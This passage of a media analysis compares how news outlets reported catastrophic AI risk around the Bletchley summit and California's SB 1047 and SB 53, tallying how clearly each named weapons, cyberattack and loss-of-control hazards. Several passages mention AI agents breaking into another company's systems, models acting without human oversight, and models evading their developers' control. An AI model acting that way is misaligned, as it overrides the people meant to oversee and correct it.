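The search also missed reports that described a hazard without using the search terms. Nerlich quotes a BBC summary of ways AI could cause disaster, including the use of drug-discovery tools to build chemical weapons, and notes that her search did not return it. Under the four levels of mention, the BBC summary would rank above many articles she did find.

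Horváthová (2025), in *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making*, a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, studied British newspapers from 30 November 2022 to 30 May 2023. She read selected articles closely instead of counting coverage, partly to see whose interests the idea of existential risk served. She states that she is left-wing and sceptical of the media's independence from corporate power. In her trial run, articles that matched the search keywords often mentioned the subject only in passing. She also found that one event could dominate headlines for months, which is a reason not to treat the first week of November 2023 as typical.

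Horváthová cites a figure from Roe and Perkins, who studied British headlines about AI from the first five months of 2023. They classed 248 headlines, or 37%, under "impending danger", more than under any other theme. The label doesn't specify the danger, and their study, like Nerlich's search and the dissertation, ends before the summit.

### Whether the warnings served the industry

AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit organisation that investigates automated decision-making, regards this kind of coverage as a success for AI companies. In Kayser-Bril (2026), *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, its head of journalism compares AI companies with cigarette makers, who answered evidence of harm by asking for more research. He argues that AI executives talk about future disasters to make present problems such as discrimination and deepfakes look small, and that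 they can then claim that only they can control what they have built. He points out that executives who called for a pause in AI development in March 2023 did not pause.

Kayser-Bril's main example from the EU is a September 2023 speech by Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission. According to him, she repeated that May's open letter on the risk of extinction, and seconds later praised the "voluntary rules" that American companies had designed. A few months later, he writes, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act. He contrasts the speech with official documents from 2016 and 2021, which listed the risks of AI without mentioning the collapse of society.

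Some of the Bletchley coverage fits his account. Musk called AI one of the biggest dangers to humanity, and in the same interview relayed a concern that governments might "jump the gun on rules". Sunak, who had made extreme risk the theme of the summit, advised against rushing to regulate. Harris, who emphasised present harms, was the one who called for legislation.

Bengio does not fit this account, because he warned of loss of control and wanted strict regulation. The statement he signed with Yao and Russell asked for compulsory registration and independent audits. The letter of May 2023 also came partly from outside industry. Kayser-Bril attributes it to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, but the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, published it, and hundreds of executives and academics signed it, including Bengio.

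The sequence of events in Brussels also weakens his argument. The Commission's 2021 proposal contained no binding duties for the most powerful models, but negotiators added them three months after the speech. If talk of extinction was meant to spare the largest developers from regulation, it failed at that point. The Code of Practice would be a better example for AlgorithmWatch, because its drafters made it compulsory to assess weapons risks and optional to assess discrimination. Even there, the change came from a drafting group, and nothing connects it to newspapers.

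Kayser-Bril offers almost no evidence about the press. He counts no articles and supposes that journalists "probably" found the end of civilisation easier to relate to than statistical bias. Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, written when he directed the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, reviews studies that measure coverage. They support AlgorithmWatch on the influence of companies. In British coverage from 2018, nearly 60% of articles were tied to industry products, initiatives or announcements, and a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. But Nielsen also found coverage of AI mostly positive, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the press focused on doom. He mentions the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who argues that extinction stories divert attention from discrimination and environmental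 costs, but he treats the reporting she criticises as a tendency in parts of the press. Most of the studies he cites predate ChatGPT.

In May 2024, twenty-five scientists who think the hazards are real published a paper in the journal *Science* calling for stronger action. According to the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024), they judged the progress since Bletchley insufficient. They criticised governments and offered no figures on newspapers. Events have since strengthened part of their case. Three months after Kayser-Bril wrote that executives' warnings relied more on *The Terminator* than on facts, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into another company's systems. The incident is evidence that AI can carry out cyberattacks and that control over it is imperfect, but it does not settle whether AI could cause human extinction.

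A claim that the press under-reports these hazards needs a standard for how much reporting would be enough. The content analyses found existential themes in only a small share of AI coverage, but whether that is too little depends on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is. It is easier to check whether warnings of catastrophe crowd out stories about discrimination, by counting both subjects in the same newspapers before and after November 2023. The studies by Nerlich, Horváthová, and Roe and Perkins all ended too early to make that comparison.

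## Press coverage of California's SB 1047, 2024

The Bletchley summit produced no rules, so coverage of it shows only how journalists wrote about catastrophic risk when companies faced no new duties. California's Senate Bill 1047 is a closer match for the EU's systemic-risk tier because it would have placed legal duties on the developers of the most powerful models. The state legislature passed it in August 2024, the month the AI Act entered into force, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

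Most reports of the August vote said in their first three paragraphs that the bill was meant to prevent weapons or attacks on infrastructure, while most reports of the veto a month later opened with vaguer terms such as "catastrophes" or "AI misuse".

### What counted as critical harm

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined "covered models" as those trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's computing threshold, at a computing cost of more than $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on additional data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million.

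Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and misuse, make sure it could shut the model down completely, and write a safety and security protocol. From 2026 it would have needed a yearly audit by an outside firm. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm", which the bill defines as any of the following:

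1. Someone creates or uses a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties.
2. Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, and a model either carries them out or gives precise instructions for them.
3. A model acting with limited human oversight causes harm on the same scale, through conduct that would be a crime if a person did it.
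4. Some other grave harm to public safety and security is comparable in severity.

The definition excludes harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. Its third item includes much of what "loss of control" means, though the definition does not use that phrase. Developers would also have had to report incidents in which a model acted on its own in a way that raised the risk of a critical harm.

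SB 1047 listed its hazards in the operative text, and its main duties referred to them, whereas the EU Act leaves its list to a recital and the Code. A reporter checking what companies would have to test for under the Californian bill could hardly miss the hazards.

Reporters covering SB 1047 could also draw on documents that named catastrophic risks. A California State Assembly committee's analysis of the bill opens with a warning from employees of AI companies about loss of control and extinction. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, wrote a briefing for journalists, *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024), that defines a critical harm in one sentence covering cyberattacks, weapons and a model's autonomous actions. Journalists who covered the EU deal in December 2023 had press releases that named none of these risks.

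### The August vote

AP's report on the Assembly vote of 28 August, published by ABC News as *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models*, names two hazards in its second paragraph. Companies would have to test their models and publish their safety protocols so that nobody could manipulate a model to "wipe out the state's electric grid or help build chemical weapons". This is the fourth level of mention, since the hazards are the reason for the tests. AP mentioned bioweapons much further down in its story on the EU deal.

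Several other outlets were just as direct:

- The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) explained in its second paragraph that the safeguards were meant to stop people from using AI for cyberattacks on infrastructure such as power plants. It did not mention weapons.
- De Vynck and Zakrzewski (2024), in *California AI bill passes State Assembly, pushing AI fight to Newsom*, covered the vote for the Washington Post. The second sentence of the Benton Institute's digest of the same title describes tests for "catastrophic" risks, such as teaching users to conduct cyberattacks or build biological weapons.
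- KTVU's *1st in the nation A.I. safety bill passes CA Senate*, from a local television station, has the fullest list. Its subheading mentions cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and biological, chemical and nuclear weapons.
- CalMatters (2024), a non-profit newsroom that covers state politics, wrote of "critical harm to society" in its first paragraph and turned to attacks on cybersecurity and infrastructure in its third.

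Fortune (2024) began with "major harm" and gave its scale, mass casualties or more than $500 million of damage, without first saying what might cause it. The other reports gave possible causes but not the scale. AP mentioned the electric grid but not that the bill applied only to disasters of that size, which made it easier to think of the bill as a burden on ordinary software.

Reuters explained the bill later in its article. Tong (2024), in *Contentious California AI bill passes legislature, awaits governor's signature*, opened with the opposition from technology companies and from Democrats in Congress. In the fifth of nine paragraphs, she wrote that the state's attorney general could sue over an ongoing threat, "such as the AI taking over government systems like the power grid". This example also reaches the fourth level, but it is closer to loss of control than to an attack by a human,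 and she did not mention weapons.

Reporters often mentioned the power grid, partly because legislators talked about it. AP quoted Devon Mathis, a Republican Assembly member, as saying that the last thing people needed was for a power grid or water system to go out. The Post and KTVU mentioned biological weapons, the hazard most prominent in the EU's later press material, but the AP, Reuters and Los Angeles Times reports of the vote did not.

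Some reports got details wrong. AP wrote that the bill covered systems needing more than $100 million "in data", but the figure was for computing. Tong wrote that it covered models above that cost "or" above a set amount of computing, but a model had to exceed both. Reports also differ on the Assembly's vote. The Los Angeles Times gave 41 to 9, CalMatters 48 to 15, and JURIST's *California lawmakers approve legislation that lays groundwork for AI regulation* (2024) 49 to 15. The counts probably differ because members added their votes after the first count.

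### The veto

In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill targeted only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialised models could prove as dangerous, and that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. Most reporters built their stories around this argument.

AP kept its sentence about the electric grid and chemical weapons almost unchanged, but moved it from the second paragraph to the seventh of 24 in the story ABC News ran as *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures*. The six paragraphs before it cover the blow to the bill's supporters and Newsom's reasons for the veto. Euronews' *California governor Gavin Newsom vetoes landmark AI bill* (2024), credited jointly to AP, has a summary line that mentions testing and whistleblower protection but no hazard. It counts as the AP story here.

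The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) no longer names the hazard. It refers to "preventing catastrophes" in its first sentence and later to turning models off "if things went awry". Anyone who had missed the August story could have taken this to mean a financial crash or a faulty self-driving car.

Reuters also became vaguer. *California governor vetoes contentious AI safety bill* (Shepardson and Tong, 2024) dropped the example of AI taking over the grid. Its fourth paragraph mentions fears that generative AI might cost jobs, upend elections and "potentially overpower humans". This names loss of control as a general worry, so the report belongs at the third level. The next paragraph repeats that the bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, wanted a law before advances in AI became "unwieldy or uncontrollable". That could support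 the fourth level, but a reader might well take it to mean an industry growing too fast for regulators.

NPR, the American public radio network, had the best coverage of catastrophic risk near the top of its report. The report, published by MPR News as *California Gov. Newsom vetoes AI safety bill that divided Silicon Valley* (2024), says in the third paragraph that companies would have needed a "kill switch" in case their systems "were misused or went rogue". It mentions biological weapons and cyberattacks in the fourteenth of 18 paragraphs, where it quotes a letter from the bill's supporters.

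Other outlets signalled danger early without naming a hazard. Brice (2024), in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, opened her *Fortune* report with AI's "most existential threats". *California Blinks*, from San Francisco's public broadcaster KQED, has "Catastrophic Harms" in its headline, and Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* has "AI disasters" in its headline. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) refers to "AI misuse", and Silicon UK's *California Governor Vetoes AI Safety Bill* refers to "serious harm". The BBC's *California governor blocks landmark AI safety bill* opens with regulation and the fear that AI firms would leave the state. Isenberg (2024) gives much of his summary of the New York Times report, in *California Governor Vetoes Artificial Intelligence Safety Bill*, to the same subjects, and mentions safety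 testing but not what the tests were for.

The levels in this table apply only to headlines and the first three paragraphs.

| Level at the top of the report | August vote | September veto |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard as reason | AP, Los Angeles Times, Washington Post (digest), KTVU, CalMatters | NPR |
| Hazard named | None | None |
| Harm in general words | Fortune | Reuters, Los Angeles Times, Brice, KQED, Engadget, Axios, Silicon UK |
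| Term only | Reuters | AP, BBC, New York Times (digest) |

Five of the seven August reports reached the fourth level in their opening paragraphs, compared with one of the eleven reports on the veto. This is probably because the bill itself was the news in August, so reporters had to say what it would do. By late September they had to explain the governor's decision, and his reasons filled the opening paragraphs.

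Readers needed to know which hazards the bill addressed to judge Newsom's reasons for the veto. He complained that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system. Readers who did not know that the standards concerned mass-casualty weapons could miss a possible answer, that the same model can draft an email and advise a terrorist.

The table includes no outlets from continental Europe, and the tally includes neither a Politico report nor the full text of the New York Times story. Published content analyses don't fill these gaps, because the international studies by Allaham and colleagues probably include stories on the bill but did not record which law each article was about.

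### Europe in the Californian stories

The veto prompted reporters to mention that the EU already had a law on the most powerful models. Axios noted that the EU had "taken a lead" in regulating AI. AP wrote that California's bill was less comprehensive than Europe's rules. In the same sentence, it reported supporters' view that the bill would have been a first step to control a technology that raises concerns about job losses, misinformation, invasions of privacy and automation bias.

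The comparison of scope is fair, but the list of concerns is odd, because the Californian bill did not deal directly with any of the four. AP did not mention that the EU's law had a tier for powerful models, or that its recitals named chemical weapons and cyber offence, the hazards AP had given eight paragraphs earlier as the reason for SB 1047. An American reader would have thought of one law as broad and the other as narrow, although they overlapped on the point that made the Californian bill controversial.

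### Bengio and Hinton against Li

SB 1047 divided well-known computer scientists. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton supported the bill, while Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor and former Google researcher, opposed it.

Two days before the Assembly vote on SB 1047, Fortune (2024) called Fei-Fei Li, who opposed the bill, the "Godmother of AI", and Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who supported it, its "godfathers". It quoted an op-ed in which Li argued that the bill would "harm our budding AI ecosystem", particularly small developers already struggling to compete with the technology giants. Bengio called the bill "a positive and reasonable step". The article also explained that supporters feared threats to critical infrastructure and the creation of nuclear weapons, so readers could connect the scientists' names with specific dangers.

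Few other reports gave both sides of the scientific dispute.

| Report | Scientists for the bill | Scientists against it |
|---|---|---|
| Fortune, before the vote | Bengio, Hinton | Li |
| AP, vote | None named | None named |
| Los Angeles Times, vote | Bengio | None named |
| Reuters, vote and veto | None named | None named |
| AP, veto | None named | Li |
| Los Angeles Times, veto | "Prominent AI researchers" | None named |
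| NPR, veto | Hinton, Bengio | None named |

On the day of the veto, AP cited one famous scientist, the "AI pioneer" Li, and reported that she opposed the bill and would help the state develop safeguards instead. AP also quoted Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had resigned over the company's attitude to risk, on how much power AI companies hold. NPR cited two famous scientists, both in favour of the bill. Engadget named Li and Meta's chief AI scientist as critics. Readers could come away with opposite ideas of what experts thought, depending on which story they read.

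The quoted disagreement was also less about the hazards than it looked. In *Fortune*, Li objected to the costs to small developers. The claim that the hazards were imaginary came from Chamber of Progress, an industry group that told AP the bill was "based on science fiction fantasies" and had more in common with *The Terminator* than with the real world. Reporters who contrasted scientists' views could have asked Li whether she thought a model might help build a weapon. Readers could then have learned whether the experts disagreed about the danger or only about the remedy.

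Bengio's own remarks sometimes concerned oversight of AI companies rather than the danger itself. The Los Angeles Times quoted him arguing at a media briefing that companies racing for market share could not solve AI's risks alone, and that "we simply can't let them grade their own homework". The newspaper introduced him by his university and his research institute in Quebec.

On 30 September, the day after the veto, the European Commission named Bengio as one of the chairs for its Code of Practice. NPR reported the same day that he had signed a letter urging Newsom to approve the bill, and quoted a warning about biological weapons from Hinton and dozens of current and former AI company employees. Reuters did not mention Bengio's warnings in its report on the appointment. Euronews covered both the veto and the appointments, but its AP material on the veto dealt mainly with the governor and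 the companies, so nothing prompted readers to connect the two.

American reporters had reason to ask where Bengio stood on SB 1047 because the bill was in dispute. They had no similar reason to ask about his views when he was appointed to write European rules on some of the same hazards, although that work would have more effect than his letter had in California.

### The campaign behind the bill

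None of the AP, Reuters, NPR and Los Angeles Times reports mentions effective altruism, the movement that Bertuzzi would later associate with fears of AI catastrophe. Some opponents saw the bill as that movement's project. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who thinks extinction stories draw attention away from present harms, has also argued more generally that the press overlooks the money behind AI-risk groups.

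The complaint has some basis here. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund was one of the bill's official sponsors, which in California are outside groups that promote a bill in the legislature. Its sister organisation, the Center for AI Safety, had received large grants from Open Philanthropy, a funder with close ties to effective altruism. Both Los Angeles Times reports list the Center for AI Safety among the bill's supporters, alongside Musk, which understates its role. AP said more about other interests, describing Chamber of Progress as funded by Silicon Valley, noting that Amazon and Google backed Anthropic, and disclosing its own licensing agreement with OpenAI.

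The bill's supporters answered critics by pointing to the breadth of their coalition, which was hard to attribute to a single movement. According to the Los Angeles Times, more than 125 people from the entertainment industry signed a letter for the bill, and the paper's editorial board backed it. Wiener also defended the bill's substance. According to AP, he argued that critics who believed the dangers were imaginary had no reason to object to the bill, and JURIST quoted him as saying that it only put into law what the largest companies had already promised.

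His second point is stronger, since a company that expects to pass the tests loses little by taking them, though it would still have to pay auditors and risk a lawsuit. Neither answer removes the case for disclosure, because readers weigh a warning partly by its source. Who paid for a campaign does not settle whether a model could help someone attack a power station, but a clause naming the sponsors would have been enough to inform readers. The same applies to the bill's opponents. NPR reported that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI and trade groups representing Google and Meta had lobbied against it.

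The sociologist Alex Hanna made a different criticism, telling KQED that legislators had concentrated too much on existential risk and that SB 1047 had received the most attention. The Los Angeles Times counted about 50 AI bills in the legislature that year. AP reported that two other far-reaching bills, on labelling AI-generated content and on discrimination by hiring software, had failed in August, but only in a single paragraph near the end of its story about the veto. KQED was also one of the few outlets to describe what campaigners were doing, reporting that Pause.ai, which wants AI regulated, had organised protests at Meta's and OpenAI's offices.

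### SB 53

Wiener introduced a milder bill, SB 53, in 2025, and Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after his veto of SB 1047. It requires large developers to disclose their safety protocols and report serious incidents, but creates no new liability for harm.

The law itself again includes the hazards. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill defines "catastrophic risk" to include a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, one that carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, and one that evades the control of its developer or user. The last item describes loss of control more plainly than anything in SB 1047. Wiener's press release, on the California State Senate website, lists weapons, major cyberattacks and loss of control over a model as examples of incidents that companies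 must report within 15 days.

The announcement from the Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), is less specific. It opens with innovation, public trust and "commonsense guardrails", and describes the law as a way to "enhance online safety", a phrase that suggests protecting children on social media.

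The tally includes only two news reports on SB 53, neither from a news agency. Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmakers Hope AI Bill Can Pass Muster With Newsom* (2025) opens with "public safety protocols" and the bill's chances. The San Francisco Public Press reported the scale of harm (events that injure or kill 50 people or cause at least $1 billion in damage) and criticised cutting the maximum fine for such an event from $10 million to $1 million. That passage reaches the second level of mention because it conveys how serious the risk might be, but it leaves out the weapons and cyberattacks the law was written to address.
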